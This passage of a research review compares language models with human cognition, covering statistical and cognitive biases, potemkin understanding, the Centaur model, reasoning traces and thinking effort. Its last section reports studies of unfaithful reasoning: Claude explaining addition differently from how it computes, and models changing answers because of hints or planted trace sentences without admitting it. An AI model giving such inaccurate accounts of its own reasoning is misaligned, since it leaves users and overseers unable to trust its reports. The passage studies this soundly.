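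Most models changed their answer to the first question when the P-value crossed the threshold. Several did better when asked what to prescribe, as had the researchers in the earlier studies. This second similarity is further evidence that the models had absorbed how researchers treat P-values and weren't simply bad at statistics.

Some of the models' other answers were less like people's. Another question asked only which of two groups of patients had lived longer on average. Adding the phrase "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study" to each option helped many models but had made little difference to researchers' answers. When McShane and colleagues added official guidance on P-values to this version of the question, Gemini 1.5 Flash never answered correctly when the P-value was 0.099 but did so 93 times out of 100 when it was 0.101. Overreliance on a threshold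 can't explain that, since it would make answers worse above 0.10.

A direct warning not to rely on thresholds alone did not reliably help either. At 0.051, it reduced ChatGPT 4o's correct answers to the recovery question from 31 to 10 but raised o3 Mini's from 0 to 37.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier except o3 Mini, a reasoning model from January 2025. The newer models were not consistently better. McShane speculates in Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) that bigger and newer models may imitate human answers more closely, including the mistakes. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score fits this idea, because it was the oldest and smallest Claude model in the test. But the idea doesn't explain why ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, the oldest ChatGPT model, answered the recovery question correctly only 4 times out of 100 at 0.051.

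### Why some biases faded

Other human errors have largely disappeared in newer models. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave models puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, such as the bat-and-ball question, and questions with a false detail that people tend to overlook. GPT-3 made intuitive errors much as people do. ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them, and the researchers call their behaviour "hyperrational".

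The change has several plausible explanations. The bat-and-ball puzzle has a definite answer, so training that rewards correct answers discourages the intuitive one. Later models also tend to write out their working, and a quick check shows that the intuitive answer is wrong. The puzzle is famous too, so a model may have seen the solution many times. A memorised solution would not help with an unfamiliar problem, whereas a habit of checking would.

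Many biases concern matters of judgement, such as how much of a budget to spend, where there is no correct answer to reward or memorise. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether reasoning at greater length reduces them. The experiment used 30 management decisions and six biases. Each decision came in a neutral version and a version with something irrelevant added, such as an arbitrary number, and the model chose an answer on a numbered scale. The bias score was

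s = k × (T − C) ÷ (n − 1)

where C is the model's average answer to the neutral version over ten runs, T is its average answer to the altered version, and n is the number of points on the scale. The value of k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction that people do. For example, if a number that would push people upwards moves a model's average from 4 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3.

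Kraishan tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The reasoning models' bias scores were on average 0.031 larger in magnitude than those of comparable models answering without reasoning, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Bias also did not reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer, though two of the models varied little in how much they reasoned. Claude averaged only 620 reasoning tokens when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's reasoning model wrote well over a thousand on average, and their bias did not reliably fall either.

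The models leaned the same way as people only on anchoring, which is being pulled toward an irrelevant number. They showed no sign of the availability bias, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. On the other four biases, all seven models leaned the opposite way from people. With only five decisions per bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, where people's choices depend on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. Anyone using research on people to predict how framing would affect these models would have got the direction wrong.

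One possible remedy for anchoring is to tell the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the bias on all five decisions Kraishan tested, but with so few decisions the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) was broader, testing 45 models for eight biases across 2.8 million responses. According to Kraishan, responses matched the human bias in between 18% and 57% of cases. Two reasoning models were less affected by framing than the other models, but showed no comparable improvement on the remaining biases. Reasoning may therefore reduce one bias but not another, so a company can't assume that a reasoning model is less biased on the decisions the company cares about.

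Language models may make the same mistakes as people for different reasons. *CogBias* (2026) uses "cognitive bias" only to describe behaviour that resembles human bias. It attributes this behaviour in models to statistical patterns in the training data rather than to mental shortcuts that evolved under limits on time and effort.

### Accuracy that depends on the wording of the answer

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a language model will do better on a task when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has exactly one right answer. As they predicted, GPT-4 could count 30 letters much more reliably than 29. They also expected the answer's likelihood to matter more than the question's.

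One test of GPT-4 used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding a message takes the same steps whatever its content, since each letter just moves back. Yet Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and only 13% when they were unlikely sequences of words.

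*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 was often much more accurate than earlier models, but it still did better on likely messages, decoding 92% of the most likely and 47% of the least likely. It also tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones.

The researchers also compared common tasks with rare versions of the same task. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are common online, but shifts of 12 are rare. On the most likely messages, o1 did about equally well with both, but on less likely messages it did better with 13. It was right every time when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time when using the second letters, but using the second letters took far more tokens. So some versions of a task may still be harder than others for a newer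 model that gets every answer right.

People also tend to do better when the correct answer is the expected one, as in the content effect. Someone decoding a familiar proverb can guess the last few words, and Lampinen and colleagues note that people reason more accurately about situations they meet often. In models, this influence extends so far that it seems alien. A person who moves letters back one at a time has no reason to find a shift of 12 harder than a shift of 13.

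### Defining a concept without being able to use it

School exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will both define and write haiku wrongly, so a teacher can find the problem with one or two questions.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalized this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat a person's understanding of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. A small set of questions can test whether someone has the correct rule, because the questions only need to rule out the mistaken rules that people actually hold. If a model can have a mistaken rule that no person would, it can pass the exam without understanding the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages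 of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether a given example was valid about 27% of the time, when guessing would be wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, completed such a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

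Mancoridis and colleagues did not give these tasks to people, which weakens their argument. Instead, they use examples to argue that anyone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. This is convincing for the rhyme, but less so for game theory, where students often learn a definition before they can apply it, or for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before counting it as understanding a concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

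Another test checked whether each model agreed with itself. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was still unreliable, failing 39% of the time when producing examples and 52% of the time when editing them. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the figures may be much lower for current ones.

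A consistent mistake is easier to predict, as with a pupil who never borrows in subtraction. Potemkin understanding undermines the usual shortcut for such predictions, which is to assume that someone who explains an idea well can also use it.

### Centaur, a model trained on people's choices

The models in all these tests were general-purpose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained one specifically to predict what people do. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote the experiments out in plain English. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to predict each choice, and called the result Centaur.

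To test Centaur, the researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants and scored the model on how well it predicted their choices. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each choice a person made. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them, but its predictions of individual choices were still far from certain.

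Centaur also handled some changes to the experiments it was trained on. In one of them, people chose between two spaceships that flew to planets with treasure. Each ship usually went to its own planet but sometimes went to the other. Suppose you take ship A, it makes a rare trip to B's planet, and you find treasure there. Out of habit, you would take A again, but a better plan is to take B, which usually goes to that planet. Some people follow habit, some plan, and others do a mixture. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when the spaceships were replaced with magic carpets, a version that was not in its training data. When it played the original game by itself, its runs showed a mix of habit and planning that varied in a similar way to people's.

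This is a closer match than a shared average, because it includes the variety of human mistakes. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that nothing in Centaur's design explicitly works out where each ship is likely to go. Centaur reproduces the results of planning, but we can't tell from those results whether it plans.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on understanding the experiments. They removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it predicted people best, and it still predicted people better than the specialised models did on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, leaving only a sequence of key presses, it still beat the specialised models on two. It could do this by learning, for example, how often people repeat their last choice.

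In a third test, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did, and Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions. That conclusion is too strong, because Centaur is meant to predict what participants will do, and the text still showed them pressing other keys. A person asked to predict the next choice would also conclude that nobody was following the order. The tests with missing information are better evidence, but Centaur performed better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it was using them to some extent.

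*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion by testing Centaur with some information removed. Centaur still beat the specialised models without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when it could not see a person's earlier choices. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from patterns in those choices. People do have such habits, so using them is a legitimate way to predict behaviour, but it may reveal little about how people solve the task and can't help predict a new person's first choice.

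Other critics looked for abilities that people don't have. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In a *Science* news story, O'Grady (2025) reports critics' complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed.

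The criticism about speed can be true even though Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it. Binz and colleagues converted uncertainty into time using a statistical model fitted to people's response times, so Centaur's uncertainty could indicate which choices are slow for people without Centaur producing realistic response times itself.

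*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism behind it and would probably do well on any data with regular patterns, human or not. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a game in which players guess an opponent's moves. It guessed people's moves correctly 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35% of the time, and human players had also been worse at predicting the artificial player. Centaur therefore imitates a human player well, but this doesn't answer the objection, because its training data came from people, and the same network might have learned the artificial player's patterns just as well if trained on them instead.

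## Do models' written solutions resemble human problem solving?

Reasoning models write down the same kinds of steps that people say aloud when they solve problems, and they tend to write most on the problems that take people longest. But their writing is more methodical than what people say aloud, and it gives fewer signs that something has gone wrong.

### Labelling the steps

The main evidence on models' written steps comes from *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, which draws 28 elements of reasoning from decades of cognitive science and sorts them into four groups. In the paper's example, a child building a LEGO spaceship decides whether to plan or improvise, divides the ship into body, wings and cockpit, checks that the pieces hold together, and rethinks a wing that fails.

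| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Properties of sound reasoning | Logical coherence (no contradictions), building complex ideas from simple ones, producing endless new ideas from a limited stock, working with concepts instead of surface wording |
| Control over one's own reasoning | Self-awareness, awareness of context, choosing a strategy, managing goals, evaluating progress |
| Ways of organising information | By sequence, hierarchy, network, rank, cause, time or space |
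| Operations | Fitting the approach to the situation, fitting it to knowledge of the field, checking steps, picking out relevant details, adjusting the level of detail, splitting a problem up and combining the results, reframing it, recognising patterns, generalising, reasoning forwards from known facts, reasoning backwards from the goal, backtracking |

"Self-awareness" here means only that the solver assesses their own knowledge and ability, as in "I don't know much about this".

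To compare people with models, the researchers wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise. Ten were story problems like those in school mathematics, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were case analyses, which have unclear goals and no single right answer. They collected 1,346 think-aloud records from 236 people (press reports describe an earlier version of the study, which had only 54), each of whom solved some of the problems. Fifteen language models solved each problem once, producing 450 reasoning traces.

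GPT-4.1 labelled all of these. For each element, it marked the passages where the element appeared and scored the whole trace 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Two people had labelled a small pilot set, and the researchers used their labels to refine GPT-4.1's instructions.

Longer traces contain more elements, and the models wrote more, with a median of 475 words against 326 for people. The researchers therefore adjusted every score:

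adjusted score = score × log 368 ÷ log w

w is the number of words in the trace, and 368 is the median word count for people and models together. For example, a score of 2 becomes 1.8 in a trace of 700 words.

### The same steps in different proportions

The models' traces contained every element that people used, and scored higher than people's on 25 of the 28 after adjustment. Models scored especially high on laying out steps in order (1.82 against 1.09 for people). People scored higher on awareness of context (0.62 against 0.51) and self-awareness (0.86 against 0.80). The remaining element, organising information by space, hardly appeared in either group.

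In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer your texts but is attentive in person, and you are starting to feel hurt. A participant and a small model, Olmo-3-7B, both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The participant used 285 words and wrote as the person in the situation, saying it hurt "because timely texting is important to me". The model used 744 words, referred to "the situation the user described", and went through the evidence and the possible diagnoses one by one.

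Some of this contrast probably arises because the people spoke and the models wrote. People who think aloud tend not to mention steps they have practised many times, so their transcripts understate how much reasoning they did. That could account for many of the 25 elements on which models scored higher, but not for the two on which people scored higher. Those two differences are small and may reflect the role each solver took. The participant imagined being the person with the slow friend, while the model behaved like an adviser. A model told to answer as the hurt friend might talk about its feelings too.

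The choice of models also limits the result. All fifteen are models that anyone can download, the largest has 70 billion parameters, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. On a larger set of problems that people did not attempt, the models used the elements in very similar proportions to one another. This agreement is less impressive because at least eight of them learned to reason by training on traces from the same model, DeepSeek-R1.

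### When the reasoning fails

People's records averaged 1.81 for logical coherence when they reached a correct answer and 1.02 when they did not. For models, the averages were 1.94 and about 1.77. People who get a problem wrong often sound confused, whereas models usually write something orderly and consistent whether or not they are right. The researchers suggest that language models may produce locally consistent text by default, so the text can stay consistent after the reasoning behind it has failed. Incoherence is therefore a weaker sign of a mistake in a model's trace than in a person's.

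The size of the difference depends on which answers count as wrong. GPT-4.1 marked an answer correct if it rated it at least as good as a reference answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the references for problems without a definite solution. By this standard, people succeeded in 507 of their 1,346 attempts. GPT-4.1 also assigned the coherence scores, and it may have rated rambling spoken answers below polished written ones partly because they rambled. Some of the link between incoherence and failure in people could therefore come from GPT-4.1's bias toward tidy prose. This is less of a concern for the story problems, which have definite answers.

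Failed model traces contained much less checking than successful ones. The score for checking individual steps was 0.79 in successful traces and 0.21 in failed ones, and the score for evaluating overall progress was 1.06 in successful traces and 0.46 in failed ones. The drops for people were smaller, from 0.55 to 0.32 and from 0.69 to 0.56. A lack of checking may therefore be a better warning of failure than muddled writing when the solver is a model. This is tentative, because the averages imply that only about 90 of the model traces failed.

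Self-awareness made up a larger share of people's reasoning when they were failing, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems". In models, it was more common in successful traces. So readers can't assume that an admission of difficulty is a bad sign from a model, even if it is from a person.

The type of problem also affected people and models differently. The models' score for checking steps was 0.76 lower on case analyses than on story problems, while people's was 0.16 lower. Models also focused less on their goals in case analyses, while people focused slightly more. The researchers think this is because models learned to check their work through reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. Redoing a calculation can verify a sum but not a decision about how to settle a dispute. If they are right, models check their work least on the problems where people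 would also find it hardest to check the models' work.

The order of the steps also matters. In the larger set of model traces, the most common opening on diagnosis problems, used 45% of the time, was to start reasoning towards a solution straight away. Successful traces tended to pick out the relevant details first. This resembles the classic finding that human experts work out what kind of problem they have before solving it, while novices go by its surface features.

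To see whether models could do better, the researchers turned the order of steps in successful traces into written instructions. These raised the accuracy of the five most capable models by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, but made the five weakest less accurate overall. The stronger models could evidently follow useful approaches that they did not use without prompting. However, the researchers compared these instructions with no instructions, so part of the improvement may come from having any detailed plan, whatever its order.

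### Asking a model to think like a student

The fifteen models solved problems in their own way, but a model might write something closer to human thinking aloud if asked to imitate it. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1, using records of ten students thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. At each of 630 points in these records, GPT-4.1 had to play a novice and write what the student would say next. In one condition it saw only the student's previous remark. In the other it also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

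GPT-4.1 did not imitate students convincingly. After one student had said only "Two atoms", it began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step", and reconstructed the entire problem and its solution. When another student said "Let's get the second hint", it explained the full solution instead of asking for the hint.

The researchers used a small neural network to convert each remark into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. GPT-4.1's remarks had an average similarity of 0.16 to what the students actually said next, rising only to 0.19 with the extra context. GPT-4.1's remarks were also much more similar than the students' own to what came before, by 0.22 with little context and 0.44 with more, so the extra context made GPT-4.1 stay closer to the topic than a student would. Some of this gap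 may reflect length, since a long explanation has more room to repeat the context than a remark like "Two atoms".

GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but it put their chance of success at 69% on average with little context and 83% with more. It predicted which steps a student would get right barely better than guessing. A smaller model, WizardLM-2, had the same tendencies.

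Borchers and colleagues suggest that the models learned from finished expert solutions, which leave out frustration, half-formed ideas and the limits of working memory. This fits the earlier finding that people rarely publish their failed attempts. But the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to act as a novice without describing how novices behave, and a better description or training on real transcripts might help. The experiment also covered only one subject and ten students.

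Both this study and the comparison of 28 elements found models more coherent than people, but they defined coherence differently. In the comparison, it means not contradicting oneself, while in the student study it means staying close in meaning to what came before. A student who gives up on a calculation and asks for a hint is incoherent only in the second sense. The studies also asked different things of the models. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, wrote polished solutions with few false starts, whereas the models in the larger study scored somewhat higher than people for backtracking.

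### The cost of thinking

Another way to compare people with models is to measure how much effort each problem takes them, instead of studying what they write. In 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with seven types of problem. They timed people to the millisecond and counted the tokens that reasoning models wrote before answering, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. They didn't time the models because a model's response time would depend more on the computer running it than on the problem.

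The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer, and the same pattern held across types of problem. Arithmetic was the least demanding type for both people and models. The most demanding for both was the ARC challenge, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees how pairs of coloured grids are related and has to apply the same change to a new grid. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, an earlier version of the study, reported the same pattern for four kinds of reasoning.

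*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlation between people's solving times and the number of tokens one model, DeepSeek-R1, used. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so token count accounted for about a third of the variation in people's times. Between types it was 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on seven averages and almost any solver would spend longer on an ARC puzzle than on a simple sum.

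Reading time could also produce a match, because a long question takes a person longer to read and may give a model more to discuss. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, corrected for this in an experiment on choosing the best explanation. In one of the 160 problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is better. Arthur chose such problems because their difficulty isn't visible in their form. With logical arguments, a model could learn that certain patterns are hard and write more whenever it sees one.

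After the correction for length, the correlations between the response times of 120 people and the token counts of seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. Arthur also told DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, to think step by step, and its correlation was 0.20. The correlation for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was 0.33, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Arthur's results therefore don't establish that training a model to reason makes its effort more human-like.

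In an earlier experiment that Hu and Wang describe, some models learned to reason by copying the traces of a model trained with reinforcement learning. The original model's token counts had an average correlation of 0.64 with the time people took, but the imitators' had a correlation of only 0.34. This suggests that the imitators picked up the style of long reasoning but did not learn as well when to use it. If so, two models whose traces read alike may differ in how well human experience predicts where they will struggle.

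Arthur also found that people tended to struggle with the same problems as DeepSeek-R1. They chose the right explanation 82.5% of the time on problems the model got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning instead of remembering the answers. It may also mean that some of the official answers are debatable, and that people and models both had good reason to prefer the other explanation.

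### What shared difficulty can prove

Solvers with different methods can still find the same problems hard. Someone who adds by columns and someone who rounds first will both take longer over 348 + 276 than over 48 + 37, because there is more to do. To tell them apart, we need problems that are harder for one method than for the other. The column adder should be slower on 48 + 37 than on 43 + 36, because only the first requires a carry. The rounder turns 48 into 50 and may find 48 + 37 just as easy as 43 + 36.

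Hu and Wang ran this kind of test on two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's downloadable reasoning model. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, problems with two numbers and with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the version expected to be harder. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when in words. Only the larger model showed the same pattern.

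These details are better evidence of a shared method than the overall correlations are, but imitation could still explain them. Textbooks use more words to explain a sum with a carry because there is an extra step to describe. A model that had learned how long such explanations usually are would write more tokens on these sums, whether or not carrying made the calculation harder for it.

Hu and Wang summarise similar doubts raised by critics of the MIT study. Dujmović compares people and models to a bird and a car, whose behaviour may match even though they work differently. Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS writes long traces even for 2 + 2, and that changing its reasoning-effort setting had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They conclude that the traces may be long because the model learned to be wordy, not because the problems are hard. De Varda and colleagues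 replied that they were claiming only that people and models find similar problems demanding, not that they share an algorithm. That more modest claim fits the evidence well. A separate criticism is that the tokens may not reflect the computation that produces the answer.

Hu and Wang tried to answer Vankov and colleagues by measuring how well the length of the models' traces matches the time people take at low, medium and high effort settings. The match hardly changed, which they take as evidence that the model learns during training how much to write on each problem. But the setting had little effect on how much the models wrote, and on arithmetic it had practically none. If the traces at low and high effort are almost equally long, they will match people's times almost equally well.

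A match in effort allows limited predictions. Someone who knows which problems take people longest can reasonably guess which will take a given model the most tokens, and therefore cost the most to run. But the length of a trace also depends on the model. On *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, the small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of the answers right, while a much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. A long trace from the small model might mean only that it was failing to find a solution.

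### Gathering evidence and weighing it

None of these measures shows how a solver turns information into a decision. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues studied this with a game in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026). Each press of one of four buttons produces red or green. One button gives red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without knowing how many in advance, and then says which button favours red. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round.

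Button A is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to give red if it is the special button as if it is an ordinary one, and 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 times as likely to give green. One green therefore outweighs two reds, since 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 is about 0.65, which is less than 1.

The researchers described how players accumulate this evidence with a simple equation:

new total = (1 − β) × old total + latest evidence

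Each button has a running total of evidence. The evidence from each result is the logarithm of how likely that result would be if the button were the special one. A player with β = 0 remembers everything perfectly. If β is positive, the player is forgetful and recent results count most; if it is negative, the player is stubborn and early results count most. A second number, κ, describes how strongly the totals affect the choice. Suppose A has given two reds and nobody has pressed the other buttons, so the chance that A is special is 52%. With perfect memory and no favourite button, a player with κ = 1 names A 52% of the time. A player with κ = 0 picks at random, and one with a very high κ always names A.

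Guiomar and colleagues fitted these numbers to the choices of people and a wide range of models. They did not use the text of the models' reasoning, so the results describe how the models behave when they reason but don't show whether their written steps are accurate. Of 50 people in a live competition, 46 completed all 100 games.

People found the special button about 61% of the time, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. The top quarter of people scored about seven percentage points higher, and random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. To find out where players went wrong, the researchers kept the results each player had gathered but replaced the final answer with the best one those results supported. Any improvement showed how much the player had lost by weighing the evidence badly, and the remaining gap to a near-perfect computer player showed how much they had lost by choosing the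 wrong buttons to press.

Models weighed evidence much better when they reasoned for longer, and some surpassed people. In one game, the results first favoured button C and later favoured A. The smaller GPT-OSS model switched to A at high reasoning effort but stuck with C at low effort. This suggests the effort setting can matter for some tasks, although Vankov and colleagues found it had little effect on accuracy in theirs. Longer reasoning only modestly improved the models' choice of buttons, and skilled people still chose far better.

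Guiomar and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more human-like, and report that it brought models closer to people in this game than fine-tuning on human choices did. However, the improvement in weighing evidence only weakly supports this conclusion. Skilled people come fairly close to the best way of combining the results, so any model that gets better at the game will also become more like them. We learn as little about how each solver works from agreement on the best method as from agreement on a right answer. The difference in choosing buttons is more informative, because models still chose differently from skilled people even after matching them at weighing evidence.

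That difference may be related to the models' habit of starting on a solution before picking out what matters in the problem. In both cases, the models were better at using information than at deciding which information to use. The parallel is loose, because all the facts were included in the written problems, while players had to look for them in the game. But if models are generally weak at choosing information, it would matter most in work where they have to find the relevant information themselves.

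## Does the computation inside a model resemble human thought?

Researchers can now trace some of the computation inside a language model. In the cases they have traced, only part of it resembles what people do, and the model's own account of its reasoning is not a reliable way to tell which part. People also misreport the causes of their judgements, although perhaps for different reasons.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

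In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the computation they traced did not match this explanation.

To add 36 and 59, the network worked along separate paths at the same time. One path estimated the sum, adding "near 36" to "near 60" to get "near 92". Another used only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

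This method needs no carrying, because the rough estimate supplies the tens digit. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum. If the estimate were 88, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a person gets by adding in columns and forgetting to carry. So a model and a person can give the same wrong answer using different methods. An answer of 105 would better distinguish the two methods, because an estimate that was too high could produce it but a forgotten carry could not.

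The network relied partly on memorised sums of single digits, as many people do. This knowledge was general enough that the network also used it outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, it used the same "6 plus 9" component to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction became 1998.

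Lindsey and colleagues think Claude's explanation of addition differs from its calculation because it learned the two in different ways. In their view, it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, and learned to add through training that strengthened whatever gave the right result. If so, human text shaped Claude's explanation of addition more than the addition itself.

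A model usually writes a sum from left to right, so a digit may depend on a carry from digits it hasn't reached yet. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that other models handle this with a different shortcut, which is to look one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, a model choosing the first digit would look at the tens, 4 and 5. These make 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do, and the model doesn't look that far ahead. The shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for longer lists, where carrying is more complicated. A person who adds in columns avoids this problem by starting from the right. Someone who knows the shortcut can still predict which sums the model will have trouble with.

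### How far to trust the tracing

Individual units in a network are hard to interpret because each one tends to be involved in many unrelated tasks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this in *Circuit Tracing* by training a substitute for part of the network. The substitute is built from "features", only a few of which are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. They discard the weaker connections and group similar features by hand to produce a map of how the prompt led to the answer.

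The map describes the substitute, so the researchers check it by interfering with the original model. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if a separate path supplies it, and the last digit became 8, which is what adding the remaining 9 to itself would give. If that is what happened, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Claude answered 91. The experiment supports the division into two paths better than it supports any exact account of how they combine.

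The method has other limits. In tests that excluded the easiest predictions, the substitute for a smaller model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Researchers correct for this gap when they study a particular prompt, but they can't interpret the corrections. The maps also don't explain how the network selects which earlier words to use. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The addition example therefore shows that a model can calculate one way and describe another, but not how often this happens.

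### Changing a hint or a step

Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it. The score is

faithfulness = changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers changed by the hint

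In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The overall score was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. A model's developer and training predicted its score better than its size did.

These figures depend partly on how one judges whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same traces gave overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones seems larger. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned a planted cue more often than ordinary models, which rarely did.

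Young also found that words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it when they answer. A simpler explanation is that the answers are shorter and have less room to mention the hint. Either way, someone who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

Hint experiments show whether a trace leaves out something that influenced the answer, but not whether the trace itself affects the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting sentences in the traces of three models. The researchers used 50 requests for lists in which the models almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each planted sentence gave a reason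 to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as that the model hated humans. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing.

| Model | Still listed the item (plausible reason) | Still listed the item (extreme reason) | Admitted the plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason |
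|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 8% | 71% | 18% |
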